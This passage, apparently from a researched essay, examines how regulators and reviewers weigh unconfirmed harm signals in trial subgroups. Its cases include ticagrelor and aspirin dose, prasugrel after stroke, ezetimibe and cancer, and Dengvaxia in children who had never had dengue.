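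A trait strongly correlated with being American will appear to explain an American result whether or not it caused that result. Testing the aspirin hypothesis therefore requires looking at Americans on low doses and patients elsewhere on high doses. Mahaffey found that Americans on low doses did about equally well on either drug, which fits the hypothesis but falls short of the benefit seen in other countries. Krumholz notes that only 280 patients outside the United States took high doses. Doctors also chose the aspirin dose during the trial, so the dose may reflect how ill a patient was, and ICEMAN would not normally apply to it.

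A biological explanation is easy to construct. Aspirin stops platelets from making a substance that promotes clots, but at higher doses it also stops blood vessels from making one that prevents them. If ticagrelor has already disabled the platelets, extra aspirin may do little except remove the vessels' protection against clots.

Opposite subgroup results can have equally plausible explanations. If Americans in PLATO had done unusually well on ticagrelor instead of poorly, someone could have explained that aspirin and ticagrelor block separate routes to a clot, so full doses of both work best. The trial's weight finding could also be explained in either direction. Ticagrelor appeared to help lighter patients less, perhaps because a fixed dose is too strong for them and causes bleeding. If it had helped heavier patients less, someone could have argued that the fixed dose was too weak for them.

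An explanation is very weak evidence for a result if people could also have explained the opposite result. Suppose experts can find a plausible mechanism for 95% of real subgroup harms and 80% of false ones. Finding a mechanism then multiplies the odds that the harm is real by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises an 11% chance to only 13%. Now suppose somebody wrote down the mechanism and the affected subgroup before seeing the results, and that people manage this for 30% of real harms and 3% of false ones. The odds then rise tenfold, and the chance becomes 55%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a mechanism counts under ICEMAN only if it led to a prediction.

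### The vote, the dissent and the label

The FDA's advisory committee considered the American result in July 2010 and voted seven to one to recommend approval. The review led to a dispute within the agency. Thomas Marciniak, who led the team that combined the parts of the review, strongly criticised AstraZeneca's conduct, and the division's director, Norman Stockbridge, replied forcefully, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Brilinta Review Sparks War Of Words Between FDA Cardio-Renal Division’s Marciniak, Stockbridge*.

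In December 2010 the FDA postponed its decision and asked for more analyses of PLATO, but not for a new trial (DAIC, *FDA Requests Further Analysis for Ticagrelor*, 2010). European authorities had approved the drug a week earlier (BioCentury, *PLATOnic Dialog*, 2010). The FDA's reviewers disagreed about how much the aspirin analyses proved. One reviewer, whom Krumholz quotes, found the hypothesis "not highly persuasive" and added that no version of it predicted adverse effects from high-dose aspirin. But Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Multiple Aspirin Dose Analyses Reassured FDA On Brilinta’s U.S. Efficacy* reports that the consistency of many such analyses helped overcome the agency's reluctance to approve the drug without another trial.

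The FDA approved ticagrelor in July 2011 with a label warning that more than 100 mg of aspirin a day reduces the drug's effectiveness and should be avoided. This was a sensible precaution, since doctors lose little by prescribing less aspirin if the aspirin hypothesis is wrong. But the label presented the hypothesis as fact. Krumholz objected that it did not convey the uncertainty, and thought nobody could say with confidence whether ticagrelor beats clopidogrel in the United States.

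The FDA revised this advice in March 2024. Its letter to AstraZeneca, *Supplement Approval*, gives the administrative reason that the label already states the right aspirin dose for each use. In the current label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2024), the boxed warning covers only bleeding, and the ordinary dosing instructions include 75 to 100 mg of aspirin.

### EMA's criteria and Bradford Hill's

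EMA's 2019 guideline on subgroups relies on assessors' judgement rather than a form like ICEMAN. Assessors consider whether a difference is biologically plausible, whether other data reproduce it, and whether anyone had reason to expect it. The company is supposed to address the last question at the planning stage by sorting traits into three groups. If there are strong reasons to expect different effects, the company should consider separate trials. If there is some reason, it should name the trait as important and plan to examine it. If there is good reason to expect similar effects, the analysis is a routine check.

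EMA's approach and ICEMAN differ most over plausibility. EMA's assessors can give weight to a mechanism proposed after the results, which makes it easier to take an unforeseen harm seriously but also easier to accept a convincing explanation that is wrong. In PLATO, the aspirin explanation would make the regional finding more credible under EMA's criteria but not under ICEMAN's.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill offered an older list in a 1965 lecture about whether exposures at work and elsewhere cause disease. He suggested looking at nine things:

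- the strength of the association
- whether different studies agree
- whether the exposure is linked to a specific disease
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether a causal link is plausible
- whether it is coherent with what else is known about the disease
- whether experiments support it
- whether similar exposures cause similar harm

Hill recommended this list for associations that already seemed too clear to be due to chance. A subgroup harm usually isn't that clear, so a reviewer who starts with the list can find plausible mechanisms and analogies for a difference that doesn't exist. Hill himself was cautious about plausibility because it depends on what biologists know at the time.

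Hill's considerations are more useful once chance has become unlikely. PLATO's investigators assigned the drugs at random, but not where patients lived or whether they took 300 mg of aspirin, so even a real difference between regions could be due to aspirin, surgical habits or something else. ICEMAN doesn't settle which, because Schandelmaier and colleagues count a difference as credible if it isn't due to chance or bias, whether or not the trait causes it. In CRASH-2, the relative risk rose steadily with delay, from 0.68 to 0.79 to 1.44, which Hill called a biological gradient. That pattern makes delay itself a more likely cause than some unrelated trait of patients who arrived late.

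### Why unexpected harms score low

People developed criteria like these mainly because investigators kept claiming that a treatment worked especially well in one subgroup, or worked in one after failing overall. Schandelmaier and colleagues mention the harm of believing a false claim, which is that patients receive a useless treatment or miss a useful one. They don't discuss what happens to patients when a reviewer rejects a true claim of injury.

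An unexpected harm gets two bad answers almost by definition, because nobody predicted its direction and safety tables cover far more than ten traits. Both answers count strongly against it, so its credibility usually can't be rated above low, even with an interaction p-value of one in a million. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of pooled trials, recommends that investigators state the expected direction of each difference in their protocols, but this helps only with harms that somebody expects.

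Low power also makes the p-value question hard to pass. In the earlier example of a trial with 80% power for its main effect and a real interaction of the same size, the interaction's p-value will be above 0.05 about 71% of the time, which counts strongly against the interaction. It will be 0.005 or less only about 8% of the time.

A low rating is therefore poor evidence that a harm is absent. The first version of ICEMAN obscured this by describing "very low credibility" as "very likely no effect modification". In version 1.1, which Hansen, Carlander and colleagues used in *Treatment of xerostomia with mesenchymal stem cells*, the wording is "minimal to no support for effect modification". Users of that version are also instructed not to apply it if the interaction p-value is 0.1 or higher, because it was never meant for claims that no difference exists. In the example with 80% power, this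 rule would exclude about 60% of real interactions. Users had been applying ICEMAN above that threshold. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review of mosquito nets, applied it to interactions with p-values of 0.94 and 0.97, although the review added that ICEMAN is not intended to rule out a true difference.

Defenders of the checklist can reply that the rating describes the evidence and leaves the response open. A harm that nobody predicted, found among dozens of slices, is less likely to be real than a predicted one. But a finding rated "very low" can still justify a retest and closer monitoring, which required only a 5% and 9% chance of real harm, respectively, on the earlier ladder of responses. Hill similarly thought in 1965 that slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but that it would take very strong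 evidence to make people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they dislike at home.

The reply is right about evidence, but the form also prescribes a response to each rating. For "very low" and "low", the instruction to decision-makers is to use the overall effect for every subgroup. This suits a doctor who must pick a treatment today and has only two estimates to choose from. Regulators should ignore that instruction because they can also order a study, add a warning or restrict the drug for some patients.

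### Prasugrel and earlier strokes

The FDA faced this choice with prasugrel, another drug that stops platelets from forming clots. The TRITON–TIMI 38 trial compared it with clopidogrel in 13,608 patients. Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 9.9% of patients on prasugrel and 12.1% of those on clopidogrel, but serious bleeding was more common on prasugrel. The investigators searched post hoc for patients in whom the harm might outweigh the benefit, and found that those with a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") did worse on prasugrel.

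According to prasugrel's US label, 6.5% of these patients on prasugrel had a stroke, compared with 1.2% of those on clopidogrel. In patients with no such history, the rates were 0.9% and 1.0%. The subgroup had only 518 people, so the difference is about 17 strokes against 3. An interaction test calculated from these figures gives a p-value of about 0.005.

Two of the ICEMAN answers count strongly against this harm, because the search was post hoc and openly exploratory. The harm does better on the other questions, with a low p-value and indirect earlier evidence from MATCH, a trial in which adding aspirin to clopidogrel doubled life-threatening bleeding in people with recent strokes or mini-strokes. The rules still limit the rating to "low", which means at most about a 50% chance that the difference is real.

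Bleeding, the seemingly obvious mechanism, explains less than half of the excess strokes on prasugrel. A damaged brain may bleed more easily when platelets don't work, but only six of the 17 strokes were bleeds. Clots caused the other 11, and a stronger anti-clotting drug should prevent those. Evidence from similar drugs is also mixed. Vorapaxar, a different anti-platelet drug, later caused more bleeding in the brain in people with earlier strokes, but ticagrelor now has FDA approval for up to 30 days' use immediately after a mild stroke.

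When the FDA approved prasugrel in 2009, it still put a boxed warning on the label against giving the drug to anyone with an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two other groups had shown little or no net benefit in the same post hoc search, and the FDA's advice for them was milder. On the label, it advised against prasugrel for most people aged 75 or over and suggested that doctors consider a lower dose for people who weigh less than 60 kg.

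A rough calculation supports banning prasugrel for these patients even when the credibility of the stroke finding is rated "low", meaning a 25% to 50% chance that the harm is real. Suppose that all the events in the main outcome are equally bad. If the finding is false, a ban makes these patients lose the drug's usual benefit, about 2.2 prevented events per 100. If the finding is true, a ban prevents about 5.3 strokes per 100. The ban is worthwhile if the chance that the harm is real exceeds 2.2 / (2.2 + 5.3), or 29%, which is within the "low" range. The investigators picked this subgroup because it looked bad, so 5.3 is probably too high. If the true excess is half as large, the threshold rises to 45% and the decision is closer, though a stroke is also worse than many heart attacks, which favors the ban.

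The same calculation for PLATO supports the opposite decision. Ticagrelor prevented 1.9 events per 100 patients overall but appeared to cause 2.4 extra events per 100 in the United States, so giving American patients clopidogrel instead would make sense only if the probability that the US harm is real exceeded 1.9 / (1.9 + 2.4), or 44%. The North American finding was rated less than 25% likely to be real, and the US finding could be rated no higher than 50%.

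Prasugrel's label forbids its use in people who have had a stroke, which also makes it hard to check whether the ban is warranted. TRILOGY, the next large trial of the drug, excluded these patients, and it would now be difficult to justify randomising them to it.

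## Testing a signal on data that did not suggest it

Researchers can no longer easily check the finding behind the ban on prasugrel after a stroke. They can still test most harm signals properly, as long as they use different data. A reviewer notices a subgroup because its numbers look bad, so using the same numbers as evidence of harm counts any chance variation in them twice.

### Why the new data have to stand alone

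Suppose a harmless product shows significant harm in one study by chance, and a second study of the same size follows. If the reviewer analyses the second study alone, it has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing significant harm. If the reviewer pools the two studies, the pooled result has about a 34% chance of doing so, because the first study brings in an excess that averages 2.3 standard errors. A second study four times as large dilutes this excess, but the chance of a false alarm is still about 16%.

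The reviewer has already used the first study, so leaving it out does not waste it. In the earlier example, it raised the flagged slice's chance of being harmful from 2% to 11%. The new data then raise or lower that 11%.

Pooling is legitimate when investigators fixed the question before either set of data existed. Fleming shows how this could work for the diabetes drugs that had to rule out a relative risk of 1.3. If a company analyses its first 122 cardiovascular events separately, it needs 611 new ones for the final test. If it plans from the start to combine them, it needs only 489 more, but to rule out 1.3 at the first look, the estimated relative risk must be below 0.53 instead of below 0.91.

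### Ezetimibe: two other trials and one question

Ezetimibe lowers cholesterol by blocking its absorption from the gut. In SEAS, the heart-valve trial described earlier, patients took it with simvastatin, an older cholesterol drug. This group unexpectedly had more new cancers than the placebo group, 101 against 65 (p = 0.006, uncorrected). The manufacturers said the result was probably due to chance and pointed to animal studies that had shown no sign of a cancer risk, according to The New York Times' *For Widely Used Drug, Question of Usefulness Is Still Lingering* (2008).

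Two larger trials of the combination were still running. SHARP compared it with placebo in people with kidney disease, and IMPROVE-IT compared it with simvastatin alone in people recently hospitalised with a heart attack or unstable angina. Trial staff don't normally see results by arm until the end, but the research groups at Oxford and Duke that ran these trials made what NEJM Clinician calls an "early, unplanned analysis" of their cancer data.

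The last row of this table pools all three trials, to show what would have happened if the researchers had ignored the rule:

| Data | Relative risk of new cancer (95% interval) | Relative risk of cancer death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAS | 1.55 (1.13 to 2.12) | 1.78 (1.03 to 3.11) |
| SHARP and IMPROVE-IT | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12) | 1.34 (0.98 to 1.84) |
| All three pooled | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.21) | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.89) |

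The two new trials had recorded 313 cancers on ezetimibe and 326 in the control arms. That is almost four times as many cancers as in SEAS, so this was a powerful test. Even if the true effect had been only half as large as SEAS suggested, a relative risk of about 1.25, the new data would have had a 79% chance of detecting it. Failing to find it cuts the odds of a harm that size to about a fifth of what they were. (In the verubecestat trials, by contrast, a failure to repeat an interaction said very little, because power was so low.)

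Cancer deaths were harder to interpret. There were 97 on ezetimibe and 72 in the control arms (p of about 0.07). Adding the SEAS deaths lowers the p-value to about 0.01, so a reviewer who pooled the data would have reported a significant increase in cancer deaths, largely because of the trial that first raised the concern.

In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cardiologist Steven Nissen (2009) objected to the early analysis. Like Fleming, he pointed out that the data could not exclude an 84% increase in cancer deaths. He added that the average patient in IMPROVE-IT had taken ezetimibe for only 12 months, too short for a hazard to emerge. He feared that regulators who accepted unfinished trials as proof of safety would routinely misclassify risky drugs as safe.

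Rory Collins and Richard Peto of Oxford replied that the extra deaths were offset by fewer cancers that had not yet been fatal, 216 on ezetimibe against 254 without it. This is correct, but it doesn't fully settle the concern about the deaths. About 31% of the cancers on ezetimibe had been fatal, compared with 22% of the others, and a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.01. Perhaps the drug caused no cancers but made existing ones deadlier. That new hypothesis came from these data, though, so it too had to be tested on other data.

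Nissen's point about timing also weakens the original signal. CTSU, the Oxford unit that ran SHARP, argued that if a drug causes cancer, its relative risk should grow over the years. In SEAS, 82 of the cancers on ezetimibe and 48 of those on placebo appeared within three years, which accounts for 34 of the 36 extra cases. After the third year the counts were 19 and 17. If 12 months is too short for a cancer hazard to show, it would also be odd for such a hazard to appear early and then stop. However, a drug that sped up existing tumours might act faster, and the late counts were small, so the timing makes a real hazard less likely but doesn't rule it out.

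California Healthline's *Studies Do Not Rule Out Cancer Risks Tied to Vytorin* reports that the journal's editors thought the findings neither confirmed nor excluded a link between cancer and Vytorin, the brand name of the combined pill. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cholesterol Drug Scare Shenanigans*, a hostile commentary, quotes the editor Jeffrey Drazen as writing that "it is appropriate to raise a note of caution" and complains that he speculated about a mechanism without data.

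The American regulator, the FDA, also withheld judgment at first. In August 2008 it told doctors in its *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review of Ezetimibe/Simvastatin* that it was investigating the drug, but did not advise them to stop prescribing it. By December 2009 the FDA thought the drug was unlikely to raise the risk of cancer, according to The Hospitalist. Fox News quoted the agency's caveat that long-term data on ezetimibe were "insufficient to definitively rule out a cancer risk at this time".

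The finished trials provided the missing years of follow-up. SHARP followed its patients for a median of 4.9 years. Its main report, *The effects of lowering LDL cholesterol with simvastatin plus ezetimibe in patients with chronic kidney disease* (Baigent, Landray and colleagues, 2011), recorded cancer in 438 patients on the combination and 439 on placebo. IMPROVE-IT followed its patients for a median of six years, and *Ezetimibe Added to Statin Therapy after Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Cannon, Blazing and colleagues, 2015) reported cancer in about 10% of each arm. *Prospective Evaluation of Malignancy in 17,708 Patients Randomized to Ezetimibe Versus Placebo* (Giugliano, Gencer and colleagues, 2020) still returned to the IMPROVE-IT data specifically to clarify the signal.

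The gap in deaths did not last. *Effect on non-vascular outcomes of lowering LDL cholesterol* (Reith, Staplin and colleagues, 2017) describes SHARP as showing no significant excess of cancer or non-vascular death, and IMPROVE-IT as showing no meaningful difference in either. Even so, a table in *The safety and efficacy of Ezetimibe Plus Statins on ASVD* (Wan, Ding and colleagues, 2021) still listed cancer, marked "uncertain", as a disadvantage of adding ezetimibe to a statin.

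A 2015 review of trials, *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*, describes the SEAS cancer finding as "further confirmed as a trend". Readers of such a claim should check whether the pooled total includes the trial that raised the suspicion and, if so, recalculate the total without it.

### Dengvaxia: a signal in the youngest children

Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by four related viruses. A first infection is usually mild, and a second infection with a different one is more likely to put a child in hospital. Scott Halstead, a physician who studied dengue in Bangkok in the 1960s, proposed that antibodies from the first infection attach to the second virus without disabling it and help it enter cells. If he was right, a vaccine could act like a first infection in a child who had never had dengue. The child's first natural infection would then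 be as dangerous as a second one.

The drug company Sanofi Pasteur tested its vaccine, Dengvaxia, in 10,275 children aged 2 to 14 in Asia and 20,869 aged 9 to 16 in Latin America. It gave two children the vaccine for every one who got placebo. *Clinical efficacy and safety of a novel tetravalent dengue vaccine in healthy children in Asia* (Capeding, Tran and colleagues, 2014) reported that the vaccine prevented 56.5% of dengue cases in the year after the last dose. *Efficacy of a Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine in Children in Latin America* (Villar, Dayan and colleagues, 2015) reported 60.8%.

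Investigators kept counting hospital admissions after that, partly because Halstead's theory predicted that any harm would come later. Hadinegoro, Arredondo-García and colleagues (2015) published the third-year results in *Efficacy and Long-Term Safety of a Dengue Vaccine in Regions of Endemic Disease*:

| Slice | Relative risk of hospital admission for dengue, year 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
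| All children | 0.84 | 0.56 to 1.24 |
| Aged 9 and over | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Under 9 | 1.58 | 0.83 to 3.02 |
| Aged 2 to 5, Asian trial only | 7.45 | 1.15 to 313.80 |

The last row compares 15 admissions among 1,636 vaccinated children with one among 813 on placebo. If the vaccine had no effect in that year, the vaccinated group would have at least 15 of the 16 admissions about 1.4% of the time. Because the Asian trial had three age bands, the chance of such a result in at least one of them is about 4%. Chance was therefore a reasonable explanation, but the result still gave some cause for concern. The difference between children under nine and older children was better supported, with an interaction p-value of about 0.008 calculated from the published intervals.

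Reviewers who thought the harm was real disagreed about whether small children were more vulnerable because of their age or because fewer of them had already had dengue. Both explanations fit the admissions in toddlers, but the vaccine would be safe for a ten-year-old who has never been infected if age is the cause, and might not be if infection history is.

The trials could not show which was right, because investigators had taken blood before vaccination from only about one child in eight. Among children aged nine or over in that group, the vaccine prevented 81.9% of dengue cases in those previously infected and 52.5% in those not previously infected (95% interval 5.9% to 76.1%). The second figure was reassuring, but it covered illness of any severity in the first 25 months, and the worrying hospital admissions came in the third year.

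In *Protective and immunological behavior of chimeric yellow fever dengue vaccine*, Halstead and Russell (2016) argued from the trial data that vaccinated children without an earlier dengue infection were at higher risk of hospital admission at every age. If so, withholding the vaccine from children under nine would protect only some of those at risk.

| Date | New evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
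| December 2015 | Third-year admissions by age | Mexico, the Philippines and Brazil license the vaccine from age 9 |
| April to July 2016 | Halstead and Russell's analysis | The Philippines starts vaccinating in schools. WHO advises countries to consider the vaccine where about 70% or more of the target age group has had dengue, and not to use it below 50% or in children under 9 |
| November and December 2017 | Sanofi's reanalysis by infection history | The Philippines stops. WHO advises giving the vaccine only to people with a documented earlier infection |
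| 2018 | Publication of the reanalysis | WHO prefers a blood test before vaccination, and otherwise limits the vaccine to places where at least 80% of children have had dengue by age 9 |

WHO's position paper of July 2016 did mention the theoretical risk Halstead had warned about, that the vaccine could make later dengue worse in uninfected people of any age. But a threshold of 70% prior infection across a whole region still means vaccinating up to three uninfected children in every ten.

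### What the reanalysis confirmed

Sanofi had stored blood from most participants, but it had taken the samples about a month after the third dose, when vaccinated children already had antibodies against dengue. A newly developed test avoided this problem by detecting antibodies to the dengue protein NS1. Natural infection produces these antibodies, but Dengvaxia does not, because it is built on the yellow fever vaccine.

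The timing of the samples caused a second problem, the one described earlier for slices that form after a study starts. Some children caught dengue between the first dose and the blood sample, and the vaccine affected how many. Sridhar, Luedtke and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, therefore combined the test with other information to estimate which children had been uninfected before their first dose. They compared hospital admissions over about five years:

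| Slice | Vaccine | Control | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected, aged 2 to 16 | 3.06% | 1.87% | 1.75 (1.14 to 2.70) |
| Never infected, aged 9 to 16 | 1.57% | 1.09% | 1.41 (0.74 to 2.68) |
| Previously infected, aged 2 to 16 | 0.75% | 2.47% | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.45) |
| Previously infected, aged 9 to 16 | 0.38% | 1.88% | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.31) |

This comes close to confirming the signal, though people usually describe it as confirmation. The first row includes the toddlers whose admissions first suggested harm, so 1.75 is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that a pooled estimate is. The second row is a better test because older children had shown no sign of harm in 2015, and its interval includes the value for no effect.

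The difference between the subgroups is far more certain than the harm in either row. Among children aged 9 to 16, the hazard ratio was 6.7 times as high in those who had never been infected as in those who had (95% interval about 3.1 to 14). Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, and age alone cannot explain it. Together with Halstead's prediction and the significant harm across all ages, this difference was ample reason to stop vaccinating uninfected children, even though no separate trial had reproduced the harm.

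### What followed in the Philippines

The Philippine government began its school programme in April 2016, days before WHO's vaccine advisers met to recommend how countries should use Dengvaxia. More than 800,000 children had received at least one dose when the programme stopped in December 2017.

Based on the figures for ages 9 to 16, vaccinating 1,000 previously infected children prevents about 15 hospital admissions over five years, while vaccinating 1,000 uninfected children causes about five. In a district where 70% of children have had dengue, the vaccine would prevent roughly seven admissions for every one it caused. That is little comfort to a family whose uninfected child became ill, particularly as a blood test before vaccination could have shown that the child was uninfected.

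No one could tell which illnesses the vaccine had caused, either. If the trial estimates are right, about two thirds of the children who had never had dengue before vaccination and later went to hospital with it would have done so without the vaccine. Parents blamed the vaccine for their children's deaths, prosecutors brought charges against health officials and Sanofi employees, and the government withdrew the vaccine's licence in 2019.

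The distrust spread to other vaccines. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. It's hard to know how much of that fall came from the harm itself and how much from the way politicians and the press handled it.

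### Telling the two signals apart in advance

The cancers in SEAS had an original p-value of 0.006, and the admissions in young children had one of about 0.03. A reviewer with only these p-values would have ranked the two signals in the wrong order.

| | Ezetimibe, 2008 | Dengvaxia, early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Events behind the signal | 166 cancers | 16 hospital admissions |
| Earlier prediction | None | Halstead's, decades old, naming uninfected people |
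| Pattern over time | Excess confined to the first three years | Protection first, excess in the third year |
| Related results | No significant excess of deaths from any one type of cancer | Weaker protection in uninfected children |
| Independent data | 639 cancers in two other trials | None, but stored blood from most participants |

A plausible mechanism did not distinguish Dengvaxia's signal from ezetimibe's either. Fleming notes that ezetimibe also blocks the absorption of plant compounds linked to protection against cancer. He wants an exploratory signal to meet three conditions before anyone relies on it: chance is an unlikely explanation even allowing for the search, the mechanism is plausible, and independent evidence agrees. Dengvaxia's signal clearly met only the second condition in early 2016, as did ezetimibe's in 2008 before the other trials reported. It is sensible to require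 all three before believing in a harm, but a regulator who required them before acting would have treated the two drugs alike.

The most useful difference was that somebody had predicted the dengue harm before the trials began, including whom it would affect and roughly when. The weaker protection in uninfected children was a second, partly separate sign that infection history mattered. For ezetimibe, people looked for an explanation only after seeing the cancers, and when they then checked the cancers' types and timing, these didn't fit the explanation well.

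This comparison benefits from hindsight. Two cases chosen because their outcomes are known can't show how often predictions like Halstead's come true, and someone who warns about every vaccine of a certain kind will eventually be right about one. Still, his theory gave reviewers a specific question they could have asked before hundreds of thousands of children were vaccinated: whether the children in hospital had ever had dengue before.

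### When no independent data exist

Before the analysis, investigators can set aside half of a study's data, search the other half for signals, and test any they find on the half they set aside. However, a study with 80% power when analyzed whole has only about 51% power in each half.

Reviewers also have to split the data before looking at it. If a reviewer finds a signal in the whole dataset and then divides the data at random, both halves will contain part of the excess. When the full study has a p-value of 0.006, as SEAS did for cancers, a random half would show a significant excess about half the time even if the drug were harmless.

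If the study is still running, events that occur after the question is fixed are new evidence, provided investigators keep following both arms. Stored samples that have not been analyzed can also help. In the Dengvaxia trials, the stored blood came from the same patients, but it let researchers test two explanations that they could not tell apart using the original data.

Checking a similar trial is often the quickest option. In SHARP, patients taking ezetimibe and simvastatin needed fewer repairs to the blood vessels used for dialysis. Researchers then looked for the same effect in AURORA, another trial of cholesterol treatment in dialysis patients, and did not find it, as Reith and colleagues report. The same check works for harms if the other trial recorded the outcome carefully enough.

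But releasing a sister trial's results early can damage the trial. Fleming thinks it was right to use SHARP and IMPROVE-IT to check the cancer signal but wrong to publish their results so soon. Nobody had planned when to look, which makes the interim numbers hard to interpret, and publishing them could have affected how doctors and patients behaved for the rest of the trials. He would have sent the SEAS results to the committees of outside experts monitoring the two trials, who could have examined the cancer data in private and released an answer once it was reliable. Patients and doctors would have gone longer without knowing about a possible cancer risk, though.

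If no suitable data exist, somebody has to run a new study with one fixed question. PRECISION, the safety trial of the painkiller celecoxib, was such a study. A decade after the trial began, *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues, 2016) reported on 24,081 patients. The hazard ratio against naproxen was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.13), and the whole interval was well below the limit of 1.33.

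A retest provides evidence only about the conditions it tests. Patients in PRECISION took about 209 mg of celecoxib a day on average, while some of the trials that had raised the concern used 400 or 800 mg, so it provides little evidence about high doses. About 69% of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug and 27% left follow-up early, both of which can hide a harm. If even half of those who left did so for health-related reasons, PRECISION exceeded the 10% limit that Fleming proposed for such losses. After ten years and 24,081 patients, doctors were still unsure about the doses that caused the original concern, though retesting an AI model is usually much cheaper.

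## How review panels handle unconfirmed harm

The FDA could demand a trial like PRECISION as a condition of keeping celecoxib on sale, but most of the experts who examine harm signals have no such power. They sit on panels that advise a company or an agency, and each kind of panel sees different data:

| Panel | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| A trial's data monitoring committee | Results by arm while the trial is running | Advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop |
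| FDA advisory committee | Briefings from the company and the FDA's reviewers, and public testimony | Vote on the FDA's questions |
| PRAC, EMA's safety committee | Reports of suspected side effects, trials and observational studies | Recommend new warnings, restrictions or further studies |
| Toxicology peer-review panel | A draft report with tumour counts and pathology | Vote on how strongly the report should word its conclusion |

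Fleming wanted data monitoring committees to check the ezetimibe signal, and such committees look at the results repeatedly. If a committee tested for one harm at the 5% level at five evenly spaced looks, a harmless product would fail at least one test about 14% of the time. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data in randomised controlled trials* lists seven methods for testing harms named in advance, and six of them are designed for repeated checking. Two of the seven spread the permitted 5% false-positive rate over the looks.

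Nobody can set such a budget for an unforeseen harm, so the committee has to rely on judgement. But it can wait for new events in the trial, which later panels usually can't. If the harm is real, more patients will be injured while the committee waits.

An FDA advisory committee usually meets in public after the trials are over. The agency doesn't have to follow the committee's vote. After a committee backed ticagrelor seven to one, the FDA still asked for more analyses before approving it. Committees also review drugs already on sale. Terfenadine, a hay-fever drug, could dangerously disturb the heartbeat when something, such as another medicine, blocked the liver enzyme that clears it. According to Ball, Reblin and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Safety Evaluation Throughout the Product Development Life-Cycle*, the FDA convened its first panel on these risk factors in June 1990 and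 had added a boxed warning by 1992. In Japan, sales began in 1991 without a similar warning.

The FDA's committees have recently lost influence. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from convening them on individual drugs. The FDA has also held expert panels outside the committee system, including one in July 2025 on antidepressants in pregnancy, a dispute about harm in a subgroup. Most of the speakers were critics of the drugs, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced".

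As of 2026, the law still requires the FDA to consult a committee before approving a new active ingredient or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. A short explanation is enough, so the FDA can settle a harm signal without outside experts debating it in public.

PRAC draws on the widest range of evidence. Mahaux, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk*, read its minutes for 2015 to 2019 and found 27 discussions of a side effect that might be worse in some patients, mostly because of their age. They then ran a statistical screen on the FDA's database of side-effect reports, looking for side effects that people in one subgroup reported unusually often with a drug. The screen flagged the same subgroup in two of the 27 cases.

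The screen did badly partly because it excluded any side effect that already stood out in the whole database. When Mahaux and colleagues dropped that rule, it caught 14. So reviewers could have noticed many of these harms in patients generally before working out who was most at risk. Missing data also limited the screen, since only 58% of the reports gave the patient's age. However, the minutes include suspicions at every stage, not just proven harms, and missing a suspicion that was false doesn't count against the screen.

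PRAC can recommend that a company run a safety study after approval, and European law lets regulators make the study compulsory. Of the four panels, PRAC comes closest to being able to order a retest.

### Sorting adverse events into three tiers

A large trial records hundreds of kinds of adverse event, meaning anything bad that happens to a patient, whether or not the drug caused it. Reviewers can't give them all the same attention. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* describes a common way of sorting them:

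| Tier | Events | How reviewers judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named before the trial as plausible harms | A formal test planned in advance |
| 2 | Recorded routinely, with no planned test | Rates in each arm, often with a confidence interval, to flag a difference |
| 3 | Rare events | Experts read each case |

The FDA used a similar division in slides from May 2024. It separated events of special interest from a general search for signals, and added a third category for analyses that reviewers run only when they find something unexpected.

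Somebody has to decide where tier 2 ends and tier 3 begins. Merck's trial protocols commonly put the border at four people with the event in one arm. The number comes from simple arithmetic. If the arms are equally large and the event is rare, with a cases on the product and b on control, the difference in standard errors is about

(a − b) / √(a + b)

Three cases against none gives a z-score of 1.73, short of the 1.96 needed for a 95% interval to exclude zero, while four against none gives 2.0. With fewer than four cases the interval can't exclude zero, so there is little point in printing it. Even four against none is weak evidence, because if the product were harmless, all four cases would still fall in its arm one time in 16.

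This border can hide a harm signal when patients are divided into subgroups. Suppose 12 people on a drug have a seizure and nobody on placebo does, which is a strong signal in tier 2. If a reviewer divides the patients into four age bands, there may be three seizures in each, and the event then drops out of every table of intervals. Anyone looking for harm in subgroups should therefore start with the events that stand out in the whole trial, then move to smaller groups.

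Intervals are more informative than a list of significant results. At a workshop recorded in *Advancing Premarket Safety Analytics* (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, 2022), the FDA statistician Mat Soukup gave the example of a drug on which 4% of patients had heart attacks, against 2% on control. The harm is clear if the interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more, which implies about 9,000 patients per arm. But an interval from 6 points fewer to 10 more, which implies only a few dozen patients per arm, is almost uninformative.

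Reading cases one by one works best for events that rarely happen without a drug, and works badly for events like heart attacks in people with diabetes, which often happen without one. Ball and colleagues warn that doctors tend to blame a drug when a case matches what they expect, and to invent causes for patterns that arose by chance. They want reviewers to also compare event rates across all of a drug's trials.

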